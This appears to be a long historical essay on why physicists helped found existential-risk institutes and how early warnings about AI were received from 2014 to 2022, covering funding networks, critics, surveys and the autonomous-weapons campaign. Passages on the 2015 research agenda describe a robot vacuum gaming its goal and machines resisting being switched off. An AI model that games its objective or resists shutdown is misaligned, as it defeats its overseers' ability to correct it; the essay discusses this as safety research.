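XLab's founding date is approximate. Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) puts it "a few years" after CSER's, but the University of Chicago Magazine described XLab as still being planned after Holz had taught a course called "Are We Doomed?" XLab's summer programme for students began in 2022.

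Physicists helped to found five of the nine bodies on the list, a lot for one discipline. Philosophers helped to found three, which few people find puzzling. The list is not a random sample, though, and would look different if it included every institute that studies pandemics or climate change.

No physicist helped found the two oldest bodies concerned with AI. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about superintelligence years before Tegmark or Aguirre campaigned on it, and Tegmark credited them with much of the argument. So a background in physics wasn't necessary to develop the idea or build an institution around it. It wasn't sufficient either, since only about ten physicists and astronomers founded existential-risk bodies, while the American Physical Society alone has some 50,000 members.

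The same people also recur across these bodies. Tallinn and Aguirre each helped found two of them, and Price went from CSER to the Leverhulme Centre, which began as an offshoot of CSER. FHI received money from Musk and FLI, and FLI now helps fund XLab. Open Philanthropy added to Musk's gift to FLI and in 2018 recommended up to £13.4 million for FHI.

The B612 Foundation is the best evidence that physicists could take up existential risk without the network. Its founders wanted to find asteroids on course for the Earth and learn to deflect them. One of them was Hut, who wrote the 1983 cosmic-ray paper with Rees. Within twenty years of that paper, both men were working publicly on threats to civilisation. But Hut chose a danger that astronomers can measure with telescopes, and he did not need Bostrom or Tallinn to draw his attention to it.

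The physicists who founded these bodies disagreed about AI. Rees told Physics Today that his worst nightmare is an engineered pandemic, or a collapse of the electricity and internet networks. Holz, who studies black holes and gravitational waves (University of Chicago, *Daniel Holz*), said the worry is generally "AI plus something else", such as nuclear command or disinformation. Tegmark and Aguirre, who put AI first, had the closest ties to Tallinn, and Tegmark also had the closest ties to the Boston rationalists and Bostrom. This suggests that physics made some people receptive to concerns about catastrophe in general, and that the network led a few of them to focus on AI.

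The network explanation fits Hawking less well. He joined CSER's board before he signed the 2014 article on AI, so the network may have influenced him. But he had already told the German magazine *Focus* in 2001 that intelligent computers might take over the world. FHI was founded four years later, and CSER and FLI came after that.

### What physics still explains

The founders of CSER wanted people whom nobody could dismiss as cranks, and Rees and Hawking were ideal. Physicists' reputation, and not only their concern, therefore helps explain their prominence. Suppose that equal numbers of physicists, engineers and nurses feared for humanity's future. A new institute that needed credibility would still put the most famous physicist on its board, and newspapers would still quote him first. Physicists therefore make up a larger share of the cause's prominent figures than of the people who are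 worried.

Reputation can also help an institute survive. FHI closed in April 2024, after complaining of "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's philosophy faculty, which had stopped it from hiring and raising money from 2020. CSER has become more secure. It launched a master's degree in 2025, with about 30 students from 14 countries in the first year, and expects its first doctoral students in 2027. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* describes a multi-million-dollar endowment for a professorship of global risk named after Rees and the donor. Rees called it a step towards making CSER permanent. His reputation plainly helped with that gift, but the two universities differ in many ways, so it can't fully explain why CSER survived and FHI didn't.

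Physicists prefer to explain their interest by their habits of thought. Holz thinks that cosmologists' familiarity with the size and age of the universe predisposes them "to see the big picture", and that all physicists have a duty to deal with dangers their science has helped to create. He is describing his own motives, and he also chaired the board that sets the Doomsday Clock. But people outside physics reason in the same way. Lipsitch made his calculation as an epidemiologist. Price argued for taking AI seriously because human brains had to fit through a birth canal and run on few calories, while machines face neither constraint. He had not seen a strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn, but he saw no good grounds for confidence that people would come through the development of advanced AI safely. Aguirre made a very similar argument two years later, using the example of the Large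 Hadron Collider.

Freedom from career worries probably mattered in the early years. In 2012 Rees was 70, Hawking had retired from his Cambridge chair, and Tegmark had tenure at MIT, so none of them would lose a job for sounding eccentric. A young computer scientist had more to fear, especially if the people who judged her work thought AGI was a fantasy. But tenure protects historians and chemists too, so it doesn't explain why physicists in particular took up the subject. FLI's other founders included two doctoral students, and Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022, shortly after his doctorate. By then the subject was respectable enough to make a career in, partly because of physicists.

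### What historians and sociologists found

Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, traced the study of existential risk from its forerunners to 2020. They give four reasons why people took so long to imagine extinction as a natural event:

- Scientists mostly denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier identified the bones of mammoths and mastodons.
- Most people thought humans stood apart from nature, at least until Darwin.
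- Religion had its own account of how the world would end, in which humanity always survived in some form.
- Until the second half of the twentieth century, scientists had no agreed way for humanity to die, apart from the heat death that follows from the second law of thermodynamics.

The first two of these reasons depend on biology, and the exception in the last comes from physics. Novelists and poets thought through the consequences before physicists or biologists did. Mary Shelley published *The Last Man* in 1826, and Samuel Butler was worrying about machines in 1863.

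Beard and Torres describe three waves since 2000. The first grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and out of hopes for a technological utopia. The second came with effective altruism after 2009 and made longtermism its ethical basis. Researchers in the third wave are less interested in ethics and draw on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy to study how failures spread through global systems. CSER's recent work fits the third wave well. For example, its director, S. M. Amadae, points out that a volcanic eruption, climate change and nuclear winter can all lead to hunger.

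None of these waves has much to do with physics, which counts in favour of the network explanation. But Beard and Torres also say that the waves are not social groups and that many scholars moved between them. The waves are categories of ideas, so they don't show who persuaded whom. Beard has worked at CSER and Torres has become one of the field's harshest critics, which makes their chapter more useful than a history by either side alone.

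Torres's own book, *Human Extinction* (2023), gives physicists a bigger role. It divides Western thought into five "existential moods", each of which begins when people accept a new way in which humanity could end. The second law of thermodynamics brought the first big change, in the 1850s, and nuclear weapons brought another. A third followed the discovery, by a team led by the physicist Luis Alvarez and his geologist son, Walter, that an asteroid had probably killed the dinosaurs. The latest mood, from around 2000, is the fear that future technologies will be worse than anything so far. On this account, physicists changed what people in general could fear, but that doesn't explain why a few physicists later founded institutes.

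Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, argued in *X-Risk* (2020) that extinction had been hard to think about because people assumed the universe would always contain minds and values. On that view, if other planets are full of people, the end of humanity is a local misfortune. *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, an article accompanying his Hear This Idea interview, connects the modern idea with the recognition that our stellar neighbourhood looks lifeless. Tegmark says much the same about why humanity matters. Moynihan's history supports the view that cosmology shaped the idea, although it covers centuries and mostly concerns philosophers and writers.

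In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community holds together by analysing its online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and that community-building and research reinforce each other. For example, a student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, take career advice from people who agree with it, join an AI company, and then write papers for the forums where she was persuaded.

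One account traces the community to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, not to physics. Yet Tegmark and Aguirre had run essay prizes at FQxI since its early years, and Aguirre co-founded the forecasting site Metaculus. Physicists therefore helped to develop prizes and forecasting, two of the community's four kinds of activity.

A study of this sort can show how a belief spreads, but not whether it is true. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea of an "epistemic culture" by watching particle physicists and molecular biologists at work, and nobody takes her research as a reason to doubt that protons exist. But experiments eventually test claims in particle physics, and none has tested the claims about superintelligence, so it matters more if the people who assess those claims all know each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*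 suggests that AI safety researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks by building their own intellectual world outside the universities. CSER's founders, by contrast, chose Cambridge partly for its respectability.

### The charge of a shared ideology

Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to help lead Google's work on AI ethics, make a stronger criticism. They coined the word TESCREAL from the initials of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians were a transhumanist movement of the 1990s, singularitarians expect and welcome a superintelligence, and cosmists want intelligent life to spread through space. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argued that these movements share members, donors and a utopian aim, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics because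 they want to improve or replace humanity. On their account, people who race to build AGI and people who fear it belong to the same tradition, since both expect AGI to determine whether utopia arrives. Gebru and Torres would rather engineers built systems for specific tasks, which can be tested against a clear purpose.

Some evidence supports the shared history. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took part in the Extropians' mailing list. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the list in 1996. His 2003 calculation of the lives lost by delaying space settlement is a fair example of what Gebru and Torres mean by cosmism.

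The sociologist James Hughes, a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 that the TESCREAL label lumps together people who disagree on politics and ethics, and makes a loose set of acquaintances look like a conspiracy. An idea's origins also don't show that it is wrong. Someone can fear that a superintelligence would kill people without wanting to settle galaxies, and most of those who would die are people alive today.

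The label fits some of the physicists better than others. Tegmark's hope for a universe full of life is at least part of the same vision. Rees expects machines to inherit the future, but he worries mainly about this century, and he has joked that he would rather be buried in an English churchyard than frozen in California in the hope of revival. FLI's recent demand for a ban on superintelligence is also hard to reconcile with an ideology whose followers want to build it to bring about utopia.

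### Technology money

Many of the donors made their fortunes in the industry they worry about. Tallinn's came from Skype, and he has invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's money came mostly from Facebook. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to longtermist causes through a fund at his exchange, FTX. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Ahmed and colleagues noted that the AI safety community was still thriving afterwards.

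Musk is the most awkward case because he has both funded warnings about AI and founded companies that build it. He co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, after his first gift to FLI. In 2021 he gave FLI another $4 million, according to VICE World News, and in July 2023 he launched a second AI company, xAI. TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* reports that xAI named Hendrycks as its safety adviser. He founded the Center for AI Safety, which has also issued warnings about AI.

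Critics draw two conclusions from this. One is that the warnings serve the companies, because a product that might end the world sounds impressive and strict rules could keep out small competitors. The other is that donors decide which dangers receive attention, whatever their motives. Tegmark told VICE World News that Musk "plays no role in our grantmaking decisions". That doesn't fully answer either point, since a donor can influence an organisation just by choosing to support it.

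If FLI worked for its donors' companies, as the first criticism claims, it would presumably ask for rules that spared them, but a halt to the most powerful systems would apply to xAI and Anthropic too. A donor may also sincerely fear a technology and build it anyway, telling himself that others would build it with less care. Many Manhattan Project scientists reasoned similarly, fearing that Hitler would get the bomb first.

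The second criticism is harder to dismiss. Tallinn's money helped create Cambridge's centre on existential risk, and Musk's gift made it possible to hire people for AI safety when few other funders would have paid for them. Nobody gave a comparable sum at the time for, say, research into the loss of global networks that Rees fears. The donors may still be right, but the number of people working on AI risk is poor evidence of how serious the risk is. Bodies with other sources of income are a partial check. For example, the Leverhulme Trust, whose fortune came from soap, paid for Price's second centre.

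### The Nya Dagbladet offer

A small group of friends who trust each other can move quickly but may skip checks that an outsider would make. One example is FLI's offer to the *Nya Dagbladet* foundation, which Expo revealed in January 2023.

The paper promoted "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should each live in their own territory. Its editor-in-chief, Markus Andersson, cast doubt on the murder of six million Jews in an editorial on Holocaust Remembrance Day in 2020. Before Sweden's 2022 election, another editor urged readers to vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent neo-Nazi group.

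Andersson and his colleagues held the foundation's first meeting on 1 August 2022. That month FLI sent a letter, signed by Tegmark, saying that it had approved the grant and would pay promptly once the foundation was registered. When a Swedish official doubted that the foundation had enough money, Andersson cited FLI's promise. The official registered the foundation on 20 October, and after that payment depended only on FLI's decision.

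The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it rejected the proposal in November. Its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) describes a seven-step process, from receiving a proposal to paying the grant. This proposal reached the fourth step, a statement of intent, and failed at the fifth, a further check on the recipient. By FLI's account, staff first classified the newspaper as right of centre and critical of the establishment, and noticed that it opposed stationing nuclear weapons in Sweden. They then found that it endorsed ethnopluralism. FLI never sent a binding contract or any money.

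Expo contacted Tegmark in mid-December. He replied that FLI had "not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia". After the magazine showed him the letter, he stopped answering. Aguirre confirmed that FLI had paid nothing and would pay nothing, but did not explain the letter. Just before Christmas, a law firm took over the correspondence. FLI later explained that Tegmark's mother had died on 15 December, the day the questions arrived.

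*Expo* also found that Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for *Nya Dagbladet*, and that the paper's website carried episodes of his podcast. FLI denied nepotism, saying that the paper had never paid Shapiro and that the proposal contained no money for him. *Expo* established no other link between Tegmark and the paper, and did not show that his brother had arranged the offer. Shapiro declined to say whether he had been involved.

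FLI's claim that it withdrew before any journalist asked is plausible, and its lawyers said the same in December, before the story came out. But the public evidence for a rejection in November is FLI's own account, and Andersson refused to answer questions. The letter is also difficult to reconcile with Tegmark's first denial, unless "approved" meant only that both sides had signed a contract. Anyone who reads Swedish, as Tegmark does, could have checked the newspaper's record, so FLI could have found it before writing the letter. FLI expressed regret and promised closer checks on organisations it did not already know, with more internal review and, in some cases, outside review.

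## How were the first warnings about AI received, from 2014 to 2022?

In April 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article in the Huffington Post about the dangers of AI. The Independent, a British newspaper, printed a version soon afterwards, titled *Stephen Hawking*. The science-fiction film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, and the four feared that people would dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They thought that dismissing the idea might be "our worst mistake in history".

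They began with the most immediate danger, that armed forces were already considering weapons that choose their own targets. Within some years, they wrote, AI might make economies much richer but also disrupt them badly. Further ahead, they saw no fundamental limit to what machines could do, because no law of physics stops anyone from arranging particles to compute better than a brain does. Such machines might repeatedly improve their own design. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

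They tried to shame readers into action by imagining that a superior alien civilisation had sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would reply, "We'll leave the lights on," but they thought people were treating AI in more or less that way. The comparison takes for granted what sceptics dispute. A message would be good evidence that the aliens were coming and roughly when, but nobody had comparable evidence about superintelligence.

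The authors complained that hardly anyone did serious research on these questions outside a few nonprofit institutes, naming CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI. Tegmark had helped found FLI only weeks before, and it had not yet launched publicly. Hawking was an adviser to CSER. So they were also drawing attention to their own organisations, but the complaint was fair because very few people worked on the subject.

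The article made little impression at first. A few weeks after it appeared, *The Atlantic* remarked that few people cared. The trade press gave it some coverage, such as Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*. The Independent's headline named only Hawking, although Russell was the only author who worked on AI.

### Hawking on the BBC

Hawking reached far more people in December 2014, in a BBC interview mainly about his new communication system from Intel. Its software learned how he thought and suggested his next word. Asked about it, he praised such simple forms of AI but warned about machines that could match or surpass people. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him as saying, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He thought such a machine would redesign itself ever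 faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

This was the April article's fear of an intelligence explosion, without the argument or the benefits the article had included. The BBC also included a milder opinion from Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. He expected people to stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time", but added that nobody could know what a machine cleverer than us would do.

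The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?* credited Hawking with reviving the debate. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, wrote a reply to Hawking, which the university announced in *Professor Murray Shanahan replies Stephen Hawking*. Elon Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat" that autumn, and newspapers began to quote him and Hawking together.

### A private meeting in Puerto Rico

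By then FLI had nearly finished preparing a conference where AI researchers could discuss the danger without reporters. About 80 people met in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, with funding from Jaan Tallinn, FLI and CSER. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific organising committee. Tegmark was the only physicist and Erik Brynjolfsson the only economist. The other nine worked in AI, including Russell, Shanahan, Peter Norvig of Google and all three founders of DeepMind.

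FLI invited no journalists to its Puerto Rico conference, and nobody could share a participant's words without permission. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on Less Wrong, notes that FLI did not even announce the conference until it was over. A press account reproduced in ePanorama's *Stephen Hawking talking technology* called it "a genuinely secretive event". The Pugwash organisers had kept journalists out in 1957 for similar reasons, although the scientists there took a greater risk by talking to the other side in the Cold War. In Puerto Rico, researchers risked embarrassment, because colleagues might think them foolish for taking superintelligence seriously or careless for scoffing at it.

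The programme began with subjects on which most participants could agree. The first full day covered law and economics, and each afternoon had more than two hours for walks and small discussions on the beach. The session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" did not come until the second evening. The speakers were Nick Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Bart Selman of Cornell, who had helped lead an earlier and more sceptical inquiry into the subject. The panel included Shane Legg of DeepMind and Eliezer Yudkowsky. McMillan (2015), in *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*, thought it remarkable that someone as famous as Musk would speak at a conference on AI ethics, until then a subject for obscure academics.

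### A letter that AI researchers could sign

FLI published an open letter a few days after the conference. By 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The number later passed 8,000. FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists Hawking, Rees, Bostrom and Musk among the prominent signatories. It also lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had led the revival of neural networks, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia.

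So many people could sign the letter because they had to agree to very little. The signatories expected huge benefits from AI, possibly including an end to disease and poverty, and wanted research on how to gain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They called for systems that are robust and beneficial, meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not contain the words "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence". Bloomberg reported that Tegmark was looking for common ground between people who thought superintelligence might end humanity and people who thought the press was giving the field a bad name, such as Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, who signed the letter.

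The more worrying questions were in an attached research agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which divides the problem of making AI robust into four parts. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification. Validity means checking that the specification is what people really want. Security means protecting the system from manipulation by outsiders, and control means being able to correct it once it is running.

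The difference between verification and validity explains how a system that works perfectly can still do harm. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". The proof can be correct while the system misbehaves, either because the real world does not satisfy φ or because ψ was the wrong thing to ask for. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible can do so by repeatedly emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. The owner should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can catch this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the specification against.

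Russell and his colleagues asked how anyone in the distant future could verify a machine that rewrites itself. Gödel's work suggests that a formal system can't straightforwardly prove the reliability of another system as powerful as itself, so a machine may be unable to prove that its successor is reliable. They also wanted designs that would not resist being switched off. But they quoted the panel Selman had helped lead in 2008–09, whose members were mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion and still wanted more research.

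They justified this research by comparing it to home insurance, which people buy even though they don't expect a fire. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The insurance argument is sound as long as the protection is cheap, and a few million dollars for research was little for an industry already investing far more. The same argument would justify halting AI development, which would cost a great deal, only if the danger were fairly likely.

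The agenda influenced later work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) presents many of its research directions as approaches to the 2015 priorities. Its title also refers to existential risk, which the letter had left out.

### What the newspapers made of it

BBC News reported the letter under the headline "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", although the signatories had asked for more research and had not promised restraint. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the headline false and quoted the letter "at its most ominous" to show that it was not ominous. *Newsletter 2015*, from an AI institute at the University of Georgia, also found the letter "rather modest" compared with the 2014 article, whose four authors had all signed the letter.

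The headlines were wrong about what the letter said, but reporters had not invented the fear. Hawking had told the BBC a month earlier that AI could end the human race, and Musk had just given a talk on the intelligence explosion. A reporter who knew this could reasonably suspect that some signatories wanted more than the letter requested. The names that produced the headlines also helped FLI, because a call for research on software verification would hardly have reached the news without them.

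Some of the AI researchers who signed were unhappy with the publicity. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015), Bengio worried that talk of extreme danger would confuse the public and put off students and investors. He also feared that unstable people might believe it and attack researchers. By 2023 he was himself one of the best-known scientists warning of extinction.

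Later in 2015 Robert Atkinson, who ran a technology think tank in Washington, accused the people behind the research agenda of "Luddite-induced paranoia". Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, called the charge bizarre and pointed out that it conflicted with filmed testimony from experts on a panel Atkinson had chaired. The label, which comes from English textile workers who smashed machines, was an odd one for Russell, who had spent his career building AI, and for the founders of DeepMind.

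*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes how people argued about AI risk on blogs and in the popular press rather than in peer-reviewed journals, so both sides appeared as caricatures. The letter had briefly united the two sides behind research that each could support for its own reasons, but they still disagreed about whether superintelligence was a real danger.

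### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, made the most quoted objection in 2015, when he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People might face that problem some day, he argued, but nobody has landed there yet, and whoever has to solve it will know far more than we do. Russell replied that if governments were planning to move everyone to Mars, somebody should ask beforehand what people would breathe. The examples differ because Ng thought of superintelligence as a distant, accidental result of progress, while Russell pointed out that companies were deliberately spending large sums to build more general AI.

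Other critics thought the fear rested on a mistake about intelligence. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes Etzioni's complaint that the fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". A chess program can play far better than any human without ever deciding to do anything else. Scientific American quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thought the pessimists were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. Its article *Don’t Fear the Terminator* makes the evolutionary argument that AI never had to fight for survival and so has no instinct to dominate.

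These points work well against the robots in films but less well against Omohundro's argument, on which Russell and Tegmark relied, because it doesn't require a survival instinct. Etzioni's point about autonomy was the most useful for policy, since people can choose how much freedom to give a program. But that choice protects people only as long as companies don't profit from giving programs more freedom.

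### Asking the experts

Etzioni tested Bostrom's claims by polling his own colleagues. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had surveyed several groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013, and the median answer gave an even chance of human-level machines by some date between 2040 and 2050. Etzioni distrusted these groups, some of which were made up of people who had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI. In 2016 he polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a title that honours researchers with long records in the field. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought it would arrive.

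Etzioni's *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016), published in MIT Technology Review, reported a survey of 193 fellows, 80 of whom replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 6 expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 in more than 25 years, and 20 never. Etzioni concluded that for the last two groups, 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

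The poll does not support that title, because Etzioni asked the fellows when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Someone who expected it in 30 years and was terrified of it would have given the same answer as someone who expected it in 300 years and looked forward to it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell made this objection in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered the poll, so Etzioni had counted one of the most worried people in the field as evidence that experts weren't worried. Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom's case never depended on superintelligence being near. The two surveys were also quite compatible, since there could be an even chance of human-level machines by the 2040s even if most fellows were right to put superintelligence after 2041.

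Katja Grace, a researcher who had been in Puerto Rico, ran a much better survey with Dafoe and others later in 2016. They wrote to the 1,634 people who had presented papers at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, so their sample didn't depend on who attended a meeting about the risks. At least some questions were answered by 352 people. Grace's team asked them to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. The median researcher gave 5% to the worst, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and considerably more to the good outcomes.

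The median estimate of 5% came from people who built AI systems, most of whom had no connection with FLI. But at least half of those who answered put the danger at 5% or lower, and we don't know whether the four-fifths who didn't reply were less worried. Most of those who answered hadn't worked on the question, so many of the answers were probably guesses.

The same survey showed why such answers are hard to trust. Grace and her colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outdo people at every task, and the combined forecast gave an even chance within 45 years. They asked others when machines could take over every occupation, and the forecast gave an even chance within 122 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. If the wording of a question can move a forecast by 77 years, neither date is very reliable.

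Grace's group repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 researchers, and the median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was again 5%. Nearly half of those who answered put it at 10% or more. So before ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation, a large minority in the field thought there was a serious chance of catastrophe. This was less concern than the physicists sometimes implied, but far more than Etzioni's title suggested.

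### Did it matter that they weren't AI experts?

TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) objected to warnings from famous people "with no connection to artificial intelligence". It appeared after Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, joined Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates in voicing concern. Marginal Revolution made the same complaint more politely, expressing respect for Hawking, Musk and Gates but noting that none of them had done substantial work on AI.

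The complaint was accurate about Hawking. His physics gave him good grounds to think that a machine could surpass a brain, but not to say how soon that might happen or whether anyone could control the machine. He usually stated his conclusion without his reasoning, so the public had to take it on trust, and they trusted him because of his work on black holes.

The criticism was less fair to the group as a whole, because Russell had helped write the 2014 article and the research agenda, and most of the organisers in Puerto Rico were AI researchers. The physicists had borrowed their argument from Russell and Bostrom, so a critic who wanted to refute it had to answer those two rather than Hawking.

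It was also unclear who would count as an expert. People who build AI systems have a better idea of what today's machines can do, which helps somewhat in judging future ones. But in 2015 nobody had any experience of controlling something cleverer than themselves, and Grace's survey showed that machine-learning researchers could not give consistent forecasts about their own field. They also had an interest in the answer, as Bengio's remark about investors shows. Rutherford's example shows that the leading expert can be wrong about what is coming, but the person who corrected him was another physicist, not an outsider. Russell and colleagues gave a second example, Richard Woolley, who held the post of Astronomer Royal before Rees and called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956.

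Tegmark later moved into machine learning, but this only partly answers the objection because he was already campaigning by then. In 2024 John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton received the Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on neural networks. Hopfield, a physicist at Princeton, had designed a network in 1982 that stores memories as states of low energy, much as the atoms in a magnet settle into patterns. Hinton, who trained in psychology and AI, used ideas from statistical physics to build networks that could learn such patterns from examples. Both were worried about AI. Hinton had left Google the year before to speak freely about its dangers, and Hopfield said after the award that he was unnerved by how little anyone understood the way these systems work.

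The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics makes it hard to argue that physics has nothing to do with AI. But it doesn't make cosmologists experts on neural networks, and the opinions of two laureates don't settle a scientific question. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thought the fear of extinction was badly mistaken. After Hinton spoke out, though, critics could no longer say that only people who didn't understand AI feared it.

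### The Asilomar principles

FLI held its second big conference at Asilomar in January 2017, and more than 100 people came. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) notes that geneticists had met there in 1975. CSER (2017) called the conference a sequel to the one in Puerto Rico. CSER's three founders, Rees, Tallinn and Huw Price, all spoke or sat on panels.

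This time the organisers wanted to produce a list of principles. They collected proposals from earlier reports on AI and asked the participants to comment before they arrived. Small groups then rewrote the proposals at the conference, and everyone voted on the results. FLI kept a principle only if at least 90% of those present supported it, which left 23. Almost 1,800 AI and robotics researchers later signed them, along with nearly 4,000 other people, including Hawking and Musk. In 2018 the California legislature endorsed the principles.

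The organisers' 2015 letter had referred to "pitfalls", but the principles two years later addressed existential risk, with the support of at least nine in ten participants. Under the principles, people should plan for catastrophic or existential risks from AI in proportion to the expected harm. They should also apply strict safety measures to systems that improve themselves, and develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and not of one state or organisation.

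This high threshold removed anything on which a sizeable minority disagreed. Under the principle about racing, teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but nobody had agreed on what counts as cutting corners or what should happen to a team that did it. In 1975, after their moratorium, biologists had left Asilomar with rules about which experiments could resume and under what precautions. FLI brought AI researchers to the same place, but they didn't stop any work. A moratorium was much harder to define for AI because the machines that worried the researchers did not exist yet, whereas the biologists could name specific experiments.

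### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Before 2023, FLI asked for a prohibition in one area, weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Human Rights Watch and other groups had been campaigning for a treaty against these weapons since 2013, and they welcomed scientific allies. The website of their campaign, Stop Killer Robots, lists the 2014 article *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* and presents it as a call for caution that also mentions the proposed treaty.

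In January 2015 Russell and colleagues treated a ban on autonomous weapons as an open question. In their research agenda, they asked whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a ban, whether the ban could be enforced, and whether such weapons would become the favourite tools of oppressors and terrorists. By July they supported a ban. FLI published a second open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The signatories argued that these weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, need no rare materials, so they would become cheap and spread everywhere as "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They also noted that most physicists had supported the treaties against nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers. More than 4,000 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed, as did many others, including Hawking.

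The danger of autonomous weapons was much easier to explain than that of superintelligence, because engineers could already build most of the parts. In November 2017 Russell showed diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva *Slaughterbots*, a short film he had made with FLI. In it, a salesman on a stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder politicians and students. Millions of people watched the film online.

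Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, called the film propaganda. He doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones for killing civilians or let terrorists buy them by the thousand. He also thought defenders could stop small drones with simple barriers such as nets, and that a treaty would not bind the terrorists who frightened viewers most. Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and a colleague answered that nobody can put a net over a city. They thought a treaty would work mainly by keeping manufacturers from mass-producing the weapons, as the ban on chemical weapons has done.

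Scharre was right that the film skipped over countermeasures, and a scientist's warning loses some of its authority when it uses the methods of a thriller. But he was confident that governments would keep these weapons scarce, and that depended on the restraint that FLI wanted to write into law.

In July 2018 FLI published a pledge not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. Over 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals signed at the launch, including DeepMind and its founders. Signing was easier for them than for arms manufacturers, who had something to lose. Diplomats in Geneva worked by consensus, so any country could block a treaty, and military powers such as Russia and the United States opposed one. At the end of 2021 the diplomats failed to agree even to start negotiating.

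## What came of the calls for a pause and a prohibition, from 2023 to 2026?

FLI first asked people to stop building general AI systems in 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Before then, it had asked AI researchers for safety work and principles, and governments for a ban on one kind of weapon.

### Six months

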